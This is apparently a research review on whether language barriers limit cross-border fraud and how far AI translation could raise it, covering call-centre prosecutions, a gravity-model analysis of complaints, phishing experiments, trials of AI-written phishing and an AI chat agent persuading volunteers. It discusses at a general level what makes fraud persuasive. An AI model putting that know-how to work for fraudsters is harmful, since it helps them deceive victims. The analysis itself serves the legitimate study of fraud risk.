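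Fraud groups worked this way before ChatGPT. The Record's *German court convicts alleged mastermind behind global investment scam network* describes a call centre in Albania that employed up to 600 people between 2017 and 2019 and defrauded victims mostly in German-speaking countries. The regional court in Bamberg sentenced the man who ran it to seven and a half years in prison, in a verdict open to appeal. The court put the losses at about €8 million, which looks too low for an operation of this size. At the wages paid in Tirana in 2026, 600 people would have cost €480,000 a month and used up the €8 million in 17 months. Either the centre was usually much smaller and paid less, or the court could establish only part of the losses.

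A group that could put hundreds of agents on the phone to German speakers in 2017 did not need a language model to reach Germany. For such a group, AI's help with German could at most save wages or improve the success rate. The Tirana call centres apparently still relied on human speakers in 2026, and neither Eurojust nor the Commission mentions AI. Agents who could hold a conversation for €800 a month may still have been better value than AI for phone calls, or the managers may have kept using a method that worked.

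Migration probably supplied some of the speakers in this region too. Tirana Times' *Europol's PANDORA operation shuts down 12 phone fraud call centres* (2024) describes raids involving police from Kosovo, Germany, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Lebanon. The callers' scripts included fake police calls, investment fraud and romance scams. The police account does not explain where callers learned their languages, but journalists report in IJ4EU's *The investment trap* that many people in Kosovo speak German because their families fled to Germany during the war of the late 1990s. They also describe high unemployment, which would make call-centre jobs attractive with or without German.

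### Recruits and captives in scam compounds

Scam compounds have also recruited people for the languages they speak. The Max Planck Society's *How to fight human trafficking and online scams* summarises an analysis of 158 posts about the compounds, written on the Chinese social media app RedNote by people who had been forced to commit fraud there or by their relatives. The researchers found that recruiters commonly looked for people with skills useful to fraud, such as fluency in a foreign language.

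These posts are good evidence that some compounds recruit workers for their languages, because they come from people with first-hand or family knowledge. They cannot show what share of workers were chosen this way, because they cover workers who had got out or had relatives looking for them, and the app's members are mostly Chinese speakers. The Kenyan man who posed as a Texas cattle rancher from a compound in Myanmar fits the same pattern, since English is an official language in Kenya. But a false job advertisement written in English will attract English speakers whether or not the recruiter wants them for their English. Poverty and a lack of jobs at home could also produce much the same workforce.

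A fraud group that obtains a language by holding its speakers captive pays for transport, guards and perhaps a trafficker's fee, but little or nothing for each further month of work. This fits the insiders' report that trafficked workers cost less than language models. Languages with few, well-paid speakers are harder to obtain this way, because such people seldom fall for an offer of office work in Myanmar.

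Every speaker, hired or captive, can also steal from the group or talk to the police. Eurojust's *Scam call centre shut down* describes a call centre in Ukraine that investigators found after victims in Latvia came forward. As a precaution, its managers filmed the staff and screened them with polygraph tests. A group that could replace speakers with software would save on supervision as well as wages, so comparing only wages with the cost of a language model leaves out part of the saving.

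### Copied pages, phishing kits and scripts

A fraud group doesn't need someone who speaks the victims' language if the fraud requires only a short text. Phishing kits are ready-made packages of fake web pages, with software that collects whatever the victim types in. The maker of a kit has to get the language right only once, and every buyer can then use the text. Lusthaus and colleagues found phishing kits among the tools that offenders used in the American cases.

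Offenders often do not have to translate anything, because they can copy real text. In the second British case, the fake websites were close copies of the real ones, so the companies had written most of the text. The same method should work in Finnish for someone who cannot read it, because a copy of a Finnish bank's login page is already in correct Finnish. Real invoices from a hacked mailbox also have the right language, terms and layout, so the offender only has to change the account number. The covering email still needs a sentence or two of new text, which older translation software could often produce.

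Copied text stops being useful when the victim replies. Templates don't cover an accountant who asks why the bank details have changed, or a pensioner who wants to call back later. Templates and kits therefore lowered the language barrier mainly for phishing and for business email fraud in which the victim asks no questions. A language model could potentially help a great deal with replies, but it adds little when a fraud group already has a good copy of a bank's website.

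The Bamberg case shows how the parts of a fraud operation that need no language can spread from one group to another. The convicted man had also created PumaTS, software that managed victims' records and ran the fake trading platform. After he stopped running the call centre day to day in 2019, he kept selling the software to other groups. The court attributed a further €42 million of losses to frauds that used it, compared with €8 million lost through his own call centre. Agents who spoke the victims' language were one of the main things that buyers still had to find.

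There is less evidence on translated kits than on call centres. Lusthaus and colleagues do not report which languages the kits covered, who translated them or what a translation cost. In the lottery case, they could not establish whether the group had made its official-looking documents or bought them. Prosecutors do not need to prove who translated a web page, so investigators have little reason to find out.

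### What arrests leave out

Cases like these are strong evidence that a workaround existed, but poor evidence of how common it was. Lusthaus and colleagues chose their two networks partly because the prosecutions had ended, and made a particular effort to include Nigerian offenders. Police had found both networks more or less by chance. They discovered the lottery scam because one of its members had bought access to hacked computers from a criminal whom American police arrested. The email fraud investigation began with a single £30,000 case used to train a junior investigator. The police files also left out a woman known as "Auntie", who advised the fraudsters and may have had authority over them, to avoid giving the jury another person to keep track of.

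Arrests also favour some kinds of group over others, because police can most easily catch people who live where the victims live, such as mules, collectors and fraudsters with a flat in London. A group that writes from abroad, uses translation software and takes payment in cryptocurrency has nobody there to arrest. Court records therefore probably over-represent groups with migration ties, which are the most likely to have native speakers. A reader who relied on these records would overestimate how many fraudsters grew up with their victims' language and underestimate how many got by with bad translations.

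There is also no total to compare these cases with. When members of the Bundestag asked how many frauds came from call centres in Turkey, the government could not say, because German crime statistics do not record whether a fraudster used a telephone or a call centre. It also had no estimate of the reporting rate. In the same answer, the government named Serbia, Spain, Belgium, Poland, China and Taiwan as other places with call centres that fraudsters use, but gave no numbers for any of them.

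Frauds that never happened are even harder to count. If a gang in Izmir considered phoning Danish pensioners but dropped the idea because nobody spoke Danish, there was no victim, complaint or trial. Yet a language model might make such frauds possible. Case studies show that groups could operate in German, English, Italian, Greek and Spanish without AI, which limits the uplift to expect in those languages. They provide very little evidence about languages for which groups found no speaker.

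The computers from Tirana may provide better evidence than the trials. Europol secured large volumes of data and plans to share it with investigators in other affected countries. If the files record each team's costs and earnings, researchers could compare languages within one business, where the management, the fake platform and the local police were the same.

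## Complaints across borders: how much a shared language raises fraud

Court cases show that language shaped whom some groups defrauded, but not how much it affected fraud overall. Complaint records can help estimate this, because they cover millions of frauds and usually give the victim's and offender's countries. In *Fraud Across Borders*, Grosz and Raval (2022) used them to estimate how much more fraud there is between countries that share a language. Both were economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. Their estimate measures the language barrier that remained despite the workarounds fraud groups already had, and therefore roughly how much language models could increase fraud by removing it. It can't show what AI has done, because the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT.

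The main source is Consumer Sentinel, an FTC database that pools complaints from American agencies, the Better Business Bureaus, money transfer companies and others. Grosz and Raval used 14.7 million complaints from 2014 to 2021. In 92% of them, an American complained about a business in the United States. The other 1.1 million involved a consumer or business outside the United States, and in about two thirds of these, the other party was American. Impostor scams made up a quarter of the cross-border complaints. Another fifth were about online shopping, a category that includes broken or missing goods as well as outright fraud.

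### The gravity model, term by term

A gravity model is a regression that explains flows between two countries by their size, their distance and ties such as a shared language. Economists mostly use it for trade. Applied to complaints, it looks like this:

log E[C_ij] = a × log(distance_ij) + b × language_ij + c × border_ij + d × colony_ij + other controls + γ_i + δ_j

C_ij is the number of complaints that consumers in country j made about businesses in country i over the whole period, and E[C_ij] is the number the model predicts. The language term is 1 if the two countries share an official or commonly spoken language and 0 if they don't. Similarly, the border term is 1 if the countries share a border, and the colony term is 1 if one once ruled the other. The other controls cover trade agreements, distances within a country, and pairs in which the consumer and business are in the same country.

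The last two terms are fixed effects, so each country gets two numbers. γ_i captures whatever makes people everywhere complain more about country i, such as a large economy or weak policing. δ_j captures whatever makes people in country j complain more about all countries, such as wealth or a habit of reporting. The language coefficient b therefore depends on whether Americans name English-speaking Ghana over French-speaking Côte d'Ivoire more often than French people do. It isn't affected by Ghana having more fraudsters than Côte d'Ivoire, or by Americans complaining more than the French overall.

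Only 15% of the roughly 63,500 possible pairs of countries had any complaints. Zero has no logarithm, so an ordinary regression on logs would have dropped the other 85%, including many pairs in which a language barrier may have prevented fraud. Grosz and Raval used Poisson pseudo maximum likelihood, which fits the expected count directly and keeps the zeros.

### An 85% increase

The estimate of b is 0.616. Because the model is in logs, a shared language multiplies expected complaints by e^0.616, or 1.85, an increase of 85%. The standard error of 0.088 gives a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 120%. Three other versions of the regression give increases of 84% to 104%, and the highest is from the version where Grosz and Raval left out domestic complaints.

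In the same regression on trade, a shared language is associated with 27% more trade (a coefficient of 0.241). Distance matters less for complaints than for trade. Grosz and Raval report that when distance rises by 10%, complaints fall by 4.3% and trade falls by 7.5%. These are approximations, and their coefficients give exact figures of 4.0% and 6.9%. Neighbouring countries trade more than their distance predicts, but they don't have more complaints than it predicts.

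Fraud differs less from trade than the headline figures suggest. Many frauds resemble services more than goods, since they involve advice, support or a long conversation. A shared language raises trade in services by 52%. If we treat the estimates as independent, chance could easily explain the gap between that figure and the 85% for fraud, but not the gap between 85% and the headline trade figure of 27%.

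The gap with total trade also conflicts with Grosz and Raval's theoretical model, in which each country sells some fakes along with its real products, and the share of fakes is the same in every foreign market. A shared language should then raise trade and complaints by the same percentage. Either fraudsters depend on language more than exporters do, or people complain more readily about fraud from countries that share their language.

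### Frauds that need conversation

Victims often don't know where an offender is, so Grosz and Raval ran the same regression on almost 400,000 complaints to a large money transfer company from 2004 to 2014. These records show where someone collected the money. With a shared language, there were 218% more complaints, or more than three times as many, and the total amount sent was 165% higher. A shared language thus seems to have increased the number of victims without raising the amount each one lost.

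The effect varies a lot by type of fraud. The percentages below come from the regression coefficients, and a dash means Grosz and Raval give no separate estimate.

| Type of complaint | Consumer Sentinel, 2014–2021 | Money transfer company, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +85% | +218% |
| Advance fee | – | +649% |
| Romance | – | +557% |
| Emergency | – | +220% |
| Fake cheques | +178% | – |
| Impostors | +110% | – |
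| Lotteries and prizes | +90% | +133% |
| Online shopping | +66% | +141% |
| Internet services | +45% | – |

Romance and advance-fee fraud depend on language the most, and in both the offender usually has to keep up a correspondence. Online shopping fraud depends on it much less, probably because a product page needs little more than a short text. This pattern fits the idea that conversation is the part of a fraud that templates and copied pages can't supply. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, since the confidence interval for romance fraud runs from about four to about twelve times as many complaints. Distance made no clear difference to romance or advance-fee fraud.

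Consumer Sentinel also contains complaints from two money transfer companies, MoneyGram and Western Union. A shared language raised these complaints by 242% in 2014–2021, about the same as the 218% in the earlier data. There is no sign that free translation software weakened the language barrier in this kind of fraud, even though the software improved a great deal between the two periods. The comparison is rough because the companies and their complaint procedures may differ. A regression for each year would be a better test, and the FTC's quarterly updates on international fraud reports might provide the data for it.

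### What else a shared language stands for

Countries that share a language often also share television programmes and legal traditions, and exchange migrants. Any of these could help a fraudster. Someone who grew up with British-style courts may find it easier to invent a convincing lawyer, and migrants can supply money mules, as they did for the Nigerian lottery scam run partly from London. Grosz and Raval control for colonial ties, which have no clear effect once language is in the regression, but they don't control for migration, media or law. The 85% therefore combines the effect of language with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

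Research on trade has tried to separate these influences. In *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, Melitz and Toubal (2014) measured common native, spoken and official languages separately for 195 countries. They found that ease of communication affects trade independently of ethnicity and trust, and that emigrants account for much of the influence of ethnicity and trust. Egger and Lassmann found that a common spoken language has a larger effect than a common native one on the extent to which two countries trade the same products, and concluded that proficiency matters more than cultural closeness.

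These findings make it likely that a good part of the 85% is due to language itself. Trust also works differently in fraud than in trade. A German importer may prefer an Austrian supplier because they really have a lot in common, but a fraudster only has to appear to have something in common with the victim, and fluent text helps with that.

Translation may nevertheless remove only part of the effect. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Melitz and Toubal attributed 30% to 35% of language's influence on trade to translation, and the rest to people speaking to each other directly. They reasoned that when a language is official in a country, residents who don't speak it can still get messages in it through translators. Melitz's earlier paper, *Language and foreign trade*, also found that direct communication explains far more trade than translation does.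 If translation accounted for a third of language's effect on fraud too, perfect translation would raise complaints from countries without a shared language by about 23%, since e^(0.616/3) is 1.23. That estimate is probably too low for language models, because they can carry on a whole written conversation, which these older measures would have counted as direct communication.

Coding a shared language as 0 or 1, whatever share of people speak it, makes the language barrier look smaller than it is. Nigeria and Sweden would probably count as sharing no language, although most Swedes speak English and a Nigerian fraudster can write to them in it. Some pairs counted as sharing no language therefore have no serious barrier, which lowers the estimated effect of a shared language.

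### Who complains, and about whom

Consumer Sentinel is largely an English-language, American system, which affects whose complaints appear in it. Grosz and Raval found the highest complaint rates in the United States and Canada, and much lower rates in East Asia. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) found that even within the United States, complaint rates are lower in heavily Hispanic communities.

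The fixed effect for the victim's country absorbs a low complaint rate, so a low rate alone doesn't bias b. Grosz and Raval's key assumption is that people in a given country are equally likely to complain wherever the offender is. This could easily be wrong. A German who loses money to someone writing in English from Nigeria has a reason to tell an American agency and can forward the emails as they are, while a German cheated in German from Austria is more likely to go to the local police. The data would then miss many frauds between countries that share German, and the estimate would be too low for languages other than English. The estimate mostly describes English anyway, because so many of the complaints involve Americans.

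Wrong locations could instead make the estimate too high, if offenders tend to pose as residents of countries that share the victim's language. For example, a fraudster in Lagos who claims to be an engineer in London may appear in the data as British. The money transfer data are evidence against this as the main explanation, because they record where the money went and show an even larger effect. But they cover only the first transfer, so money collected by a mule in London counts as going to Britain even if the mule sends it on to Nigeria the same day.

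### A second source on where offenders are

*Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 online survey of 92 experts who investigate cybercriminals for a living, out of 245 contacted. For each of five kinds of crime, including scams, the experts could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country they named from 1 to 10 on the impact of its offenders, their professionalism and their technical skill. A country's score for scams is its average rating, multiplied by the share of experts who named it and then by ten, so the maximum is 100.

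Nigeria scored 52 for scams. Among the 15 countries with the highest overall scores on the index, the next were the United States (23), Russia (22), China (16), Romania (13) and India (13), with Ghana at 10. These scores agree with the complaint data for Nigeria and Ghana, but less well for Canada, which isn't in the top 15 even though it was the subject of 171,000 complaints in Consumer Sentinel, more than any country except the United States. Some of those complaints probably came from Canadians about local businesses, and Grosz and Raval think the estimated fraud rates for both Canada and the United States are inflated.

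Experts are a better source than technical records on where offenders are based. The University of Oxford (2024) quotes Lusthaus as saying that attempts to locate offenders from technical data will fail because offenders route attacks through infrastructure around the world. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* mapped the internet addresses involved in cybercrime and found most of them in high-income regions and few in Africa outside South Africa. Nigerian groups would be almost entirely missing from a map like this.

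But the index can't confirm the effect of language, because it covers offenders' countries and not their victims'. Like the complaint data, it also probably gives too much weight to fraud that targets English speakers, because the experts surveyed see more of it. Bruce and colleagues recruited only English speakers and wrote the survey in English. Of the experts whose region they report, three quarters came from Europe or North America, while eight people came from Africa and three from South America.

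French-speaking West Africa may be an example. Grosz and Raval estimate a fraud rate for each country by comparing its fixed effects for complaints and for trade. Benin, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire all have higher rates than Nigeria, but none is in the index's top 15. This is partly because the rates are relative to exports, while the experts judged overall significance, which favours a country as large as Nigeria. The experts may also have seen less fraud in French.

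### What better translation did to lawful trade

None of this evidence comes from a change in the language barrier. The barrier fell suddenly for lawful trade on eBay in 2014, when the company replaced Bing's translation software with its own for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The new system translated their searches into English from May, and the titles of American listings into Spanish from July. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared the change in American exports to these countries on eBay with the change in exports to countries without the new system. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the Christmas season.

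The improvement in translation was modest. When three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches, a majority accepted 84.4% of Bing's and 91.4% of eBay's. Exports still rose by 17.5% in quantity over six months, or by 13.1% in value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the increase at 10.9% in the version published in 2019, which is the figure to use. In the working paper, gains were also larger for unusual items than for standard ones such as phones, and for listings with longer titles. This supports translation as the cause, because shoppers can recognise a phone model in any language.

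The study is a useful guide to fraud because it measures improvement over existing translation software, which is the right baseline for uplift. It also separates the effect of language from that of culture, since Mexico was as culturally distant from the United States in August 2014 as in April. A small upgrade raised exports by a percentage more than a third as large as the 27% that Grosz and Raval associate with sharing a language. Either cross-country comparisons understate the effect of the language barrier, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect, or online shoppers respond unusually strongly to translation.

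The second explanation is at least partly right. An eBay shopper is already looking for something to buy, and eBay handles the payment and any dispute. A fraudster has to create the demand, answer questions from suspicious victims and get the money out. According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, Brynjolfsson warned against generalising too much, because eBay needed few other changes to benefit from the software.

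In the VoxEU column, Melitz and Toubal also objected that the extra sales may have replaced sales by other American sellers or exports to other regions, and argued that gravity models have the same limitation. They also asked whether translation would ever improve enough for firms to lose interest in hiring native speakers. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that better machine translation has reduced demand for foreign language skills in the United States. If fraud groups respond in the same way, some of AI's effect will be to lower their wage costs, not to add victims.

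### If the barrier disappeared

To see what these estimates would mean for one country, suppose its residents make 100 complaints a year about fraud from abroad, 60 about offenders in countries that share its language and 40 about offenders elsewhere. If the whole 85% were due to language and the barrier vanished, the 40 would become 40 × 1.85 = 74 and the total would rise to 134. In general, the total grows by the fraction s × (e^b − 1), where s is the share of complaints about offenders in countries without a shared language.

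| Assumed rise in fraud from countries without a shared language | Complaints about those countries | All complaints from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100 |
| 10.9%, as for eBay exports | 44 | 104 |
| 23%, if translation removes a third of the effect | 49 | 109 |
| 56%, the low end of the confidence interval | 62 | 122 |
| 85%, the main estimate | 74 | 134 |
| 120%, the high end | 88 | 148 |
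| 218%, the money transfer estimate | 127 | 187 |

The choice of assumption matters far more than the statistical uncertainty. The figure of 134 is an illustration and not a forecast, because it also depends on several conditions that probably don't hold:

1. AI removes the barrier completely, in speech as well as in writing and in every language. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), by Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, estimates that the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages than their other characteristics would predict. The lab attributes this to worse performance in those languages. It studied ordinary users and not fraudsters, but both face the same models.
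2. Fraud groups have the staff to take on new victims without giving up old ones. If the total stayed at 100 and only its origin changed, about 55 complaints would concern countries without a shared language and 45 the others.
3. Offenders who don't share the victim's language can get the money out as easily as those who do.
4. Victims go on reporting at the same rate and still name the right country. Fluent text could weaken both, since it makes it easier for an offender abroad to pass as a local business. The complaint would then count as domestic, and the data would show less cross-border fraud just as there was more of it.

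## Experiments and behavioural studies: does fluency make people comply?

If a shared language raises fraud because of the language itself, people should respond more often to strangers who write in the recipient's language, and more often to fluent writing than to clumsy writing. Experiments can test both claims by changing only the message. Researchers have fairly good evidence on own-language messages, but little on how much fluency adds once a message is in the right language. That gap matters for measuring AI's effect, because offenders could already get a rough translation for free.

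### Messages in the recipient's own language

In *Why They Ignore English Emails*, Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) surveyed 862 non-native English speakers (284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese). In a role-play, participants decided what to do with emails in English and in their own language. They were more likely to ignore the English emails without looking at them carefully, especially if they lacked confidence in their English. The German and South Korean participants also generally followed instructions in emails in their own language without checking them carefully. Hasegawa and colleagues name only these two nationalities, so the Japanese participants were probably more cautious.

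Weak English therefore protects people from English phishing, though not because they recognise it. In the journal version of the study, *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (2022), participants' concerns included trouble understanding the content and trouble noticing errors or unnatural wording. They also received English phishing regularly, so fraudsters were already reaching such people but losing many of them to the language barrier. A message in Korean would remove that barrier for a Korean reader, but the reader would also notice its mistakes much more easily, which is why fluency could matter. The role-play can't show how much it matters, because participants had nothing at stake.

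The closest field test is *Language as Lure* (2025), in which Spero, Seow and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 2,000 government employees in a Melanesian country, one a month for four months, in English or in the local language. All the employees were competent in both. Two emails were commercial, a delivery notice and an airline offer, and two were personal requests, one to look over a budget and one to look over a church document. The personal requests drew more clicks in the local language than in English. According to the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025), more than 30% of recipients clicked on the church email in the local language, over twice the rate for the English version.

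Spero and colleagues suggest that people reason more emotionally in their own language, that Melanesian societies place great weight on helping, and that people favour members of their own group. PMN News' *Church-linked phishing emails in Pacific languages have high success rates* reports that many participants also thought scammers would not use their language, or that government systems would stop them. That trust may fade once fraud in a language becomes common, so the first groups to use a small language may gain more than those that follow.

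This trial only partly tests the effect of removing language barriers. It measures what an offender gains by switching from English to the victims' own language when the victims read English well. The gain could be larger among people who don't. The trial also had no clumsy version in the local language, so it can't show how much a language model would add beyond older translation software.

Writing in the target's native language does not always help a fraudster. In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues showed simulated emails to 400 US residents who were fluent in English. A quarter were native English speakers, and the rest had grown up with Mandarin, Korean or Spanish. The non-native speakers were less likely to fall for phishing than the native speakers, and some described unease about emails in their native language. That unease makes sense for someone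 whose bank and employer write in English, since a Korean email from an American bank would look out of place. The native language helps a fraudster who poses as someone likely to use it, such as the fake Chinese police who target Chinese speakers in the United States.

People with very little English may be almost completely protected from phishing emails written in English. In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to three groups in the United States: 19 recently resettled African refugees, 142 African students and 184 US-born students. Some students in both groups gave away personal data, but none of the refugees interacted with the emails. Menon and colleagues suggest that limited English may have shielded the refugees. However, the refugees were also uncomfortable with computers and did not check their email every day, so they might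 not have read an email in Swahili either.

Susceptibility also differs between countries for reasons unrelated to the quality of the text. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) reports how well 300 Germans and 300 Japanese recognised phishing links in a test that native speakers had adapted for each group. The Germans fell for fewer phishing links than an American sample had, while the Japanese fell for slightly more without the training exercises under test. Both groups read well-written instructions in their own language, so a higher click rate in one country is not evidence that offenders write its language better.

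### Do mistakes put people off?

To find out what fluency adds, researchers would have to send the same message with and without mistakes. None of the studies here does that. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), the researchers put spelling errors and other warning signs in every phishing email they sent. Click rates were still high, and the researchers speculated that such clues were not decisive for many users. But they sent no clean version, so clean emails might have drawn a tenth more clicks or twice as many. Menon and colleagues kept grammatical errors out of all their emails, so their study can't show what fluency adds either.

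A message's content may matter more than its fluency. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), researchers asked people how they would respond to AI-written phishing emails with different amounts of detail about their workplace. The most personalised emails were the most convincing, but details that were wrong, vague or inappropriate raised suspicion. A fluent Finnish email claiming to come from a pension office that doesn't exist could therefore be less convincing than a clumsy one that names the right office.

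In the same survey, as the emails became more personal, participants who would not have clicked became less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. The survey measured stated intentions rather than real behaviour, and it varied the emails' detail, not their fluency. But if fluency has the same effect, people would report a smaller share of phishing attempts as the phishing improved, and fraud reports would understate the increase in attempts.

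### Trials of AI-written fraud

The largest trial of personalised phishing, which Czybik and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covered 7,741 staff at a German university. Of the staff sent personalised emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% of those sent generic ones, but part of this gap comes from who received which email. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff who had none. A smaller group with public information also received generic emails, and 32 of the 547 whose emails arrived (5.9%) clicked, compared with 10.4% of those whose personalised emails arrived. Personalisation therefore still raised clicks by a little under 80% among similar people.

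Fluency can't explain the differences among the personalised emails, because language models wrote all of them in the same way. Recipients with the least public information clicked 12.7% of the time, while those with the most clicked only 6.3% of the time. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details. People with more public information may also be warier.

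The trial does not test the effect of removing language barriers. Its emails went out in English or the local language, but the researchers did not report results by language. All the rates are probably lower than they would be elsewhere, because staff had received a warning about phishing exercises a week before the first email.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the experiment in which automated and expert emails both drew clicks from 54% of recipients. Emails that AI wrote with human help reached 56%, but with 101 participants in four groups, or about 25 in each, that difference is less than one person. With groups this small, the true rates for automated and expert emails could also easily differ by 20 points in either direction. The gap between 54% and the 12% for ordinary scam emails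 is too large to attribute to chance. This experiment does not test the effect of removing language barriers either.

The frauds that depend most on language take weeks of conversation rather than a single click. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also ran a week-long trial of such a conversation. Volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Volunteers also gave the AI agent higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap).

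The trust result is firmer than the compliance result. Ten of the 32 people who started the main trial withdrew, so the percentages mean that about ten of the remaining 22 complied with the AI agent and four with a human. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. Because every volunteer met both partners, a proper test depends on how many of them installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI agent, p is 0.03. If none of them did, p is 0.18, and chance could well explain the difference. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the AI agent recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may simply have preferred the tool.

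This trial does not test the effect of removing language barriers, because all the volunteers were proficient in English. The AI agent seems to have won them over by paying attention to them. Volunteers called it a good listener and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Its messages included small deliberate typos, which evidently did not make volunteers distrust it. The result suggests that AI could replace much of the labour in a long fraud, at least when compared with moderately trained amateurs. The trial did not compare it with real scammers, who have months of practice. An agent that writes Finnish as well as it writes English might do as well with Finns, but none of these trials tested that.

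We also learn little from these trials about older adults, whose savings attract fraudsters. The 22 volunteers in the WhatsApp trial ranged in age from 18 to over 65 but were too few to divide by age, and Czybik and colleagues had no information on their participants' ages. In the American sample of *URL Inspection Tasks*, age made no clear difference to who fell for phishing, although older users benefited less from the training exercises. A trial with older adults outside the English-speaking world would be especially useful, because in many countries they know less English than their grandchildren and so have more protection to lose if AI removes the language barrier.

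### Filters in other languages

A fluent phishing email still has to get past filters to reach the inbox. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models as filters on the same emails in English and in translation. The table gives the share of 170 legitimate emails in each language that a model wrongly labelled as phishing.

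| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

Every model raised more false alarms in every translated language than in English. The effect on how well the models detect phishing is much less certain, because each language had only nine phishing emails. The models caught eight or nine of them in every language, including English. A filter that missed a quarter of all phishing would still catch nine out of nine about once in 13 tries, so this sample is too small to show whether translated phishing gets through more often.

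False alarms can help offenders indirectly. In Bangla, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 52 legitimate emails along with the nine phishing ones, so about six in seven of its warnings were wrong. An organisation with such a filter would probably loosen it, or its staff would stop paying attention to its warnings. Some of these false alarms may come from the test itself, since a legitimate English business email can look strange when translated into Bangla. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

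In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui tested smaller detection models on Japanese emails and concluded that models built for Japanese do better than multilingual ones. But the accuracy figures they highlight are nearly equal, at 95.0% for a multilingual model and 94.9% for a Japanese one. They also cite 99.4% accuracy in an earlier English test. The error rate was about eight times higher in Japanese, though the two tests used different emails, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

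Giovanni Russello, who led the Pacific study, told PMN News that filters are less effective for languages like Samoan because they learn from large collections of text. Once offenders can write a low-resource language, its speakers may therefore be badly protected, because they don't expect fraud in their language and their filters have had little of it to learn from. But even in a widely used language, a filter may do little to stop well-written phishing. When Czybik and colleagues tested the German university's spam filter on their emails, it flagged one out of 3,949.

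### The missing experiment

All these studies vary what the recipient or the filter sees. Much less is known about what offenders can do in a language they don't speak. In *Email Babel*, Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2017) set up 30 decoy Gmail accounts in English, Romanian and Greek, hid bank details in them and watched what intruders did. Intruders were more likely to find the bank details in the Greek accounts, although the researchers had expected Greek to slow them down. Some intruders may have known Greek, and 30 accounts is a small sample, but the result suggests that years before ChatGPT, a foreign language was not much of an obstacle to searching a stolen mailbox. AI probably helps business email fraudsters more with writing emails than with reading stolen ones to find invoices.

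None of the studies here measures how much removing a language barrier helps offenders. An experiment to measure this would need people to play the offender in a language they know and in one they don't, with and without a language model. Participants without a language model should have older translation software, because a real offender would. They would all write to native speakers who had agreed to join a study of online conversation, and would end with a harmless request, such as installing an app. Other native speakers, who did not know how each message was produced, would judge whether a competent speaker had written it. The table uses invented compliance rates to show what the results might look like.

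| | Without a language model | With a language model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language the role-player knows | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
| Language the role-player doesn't know | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

The first column shows the language barrier before AI, which is the gap between 8% and 5%. The language model adds three points in the unfamiliar language, but it also adds one point in the familiar one, perhaps through better arguments or quicker replies, so only two of the three points come from removing the language barrier. The role-players who know the language also stand in for hired speakers. Hiring a speaker and using the model in an unfamiliar language both reach 8% here, so an offender who could hire a speaker would save only wages by using the model instead.

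Each role-player should work in a language they speak and one they don't. For example, half could be Spanish speakers with no Finnish and half Finnish speakers with no Spanish. Otherwise, if Finns are more suspicious than Spaniards, their suspicion would look like the effect of a language barrier. If the native judges took the AI-assisted messages for a competent speaker's work but compliance still didn't rise, poor language had not been limiting the offender's success.

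Such an experiment needs many participants, because few people comply. To compare two groups, or arms, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of compliance. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 people per arm. A starting rate of 5% is realistic for a single email, since two earlier training exercises at the German university drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients.

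That number is enough to show that AI helps in an unfamiliar language. Showing that it helps more there than in a familiar language takes far more people, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four arms. For the two-point difference in the table, each arm would need about 5,400 people, or more than 21,000 altogether. Some role-players are also more persuasive than others, so the answers each one gets are not independent. If each wrote to 50 people and the correlation between those people's answers was only 0.02, the sample would have to grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, from 1,060 people per arm to about 2,100.

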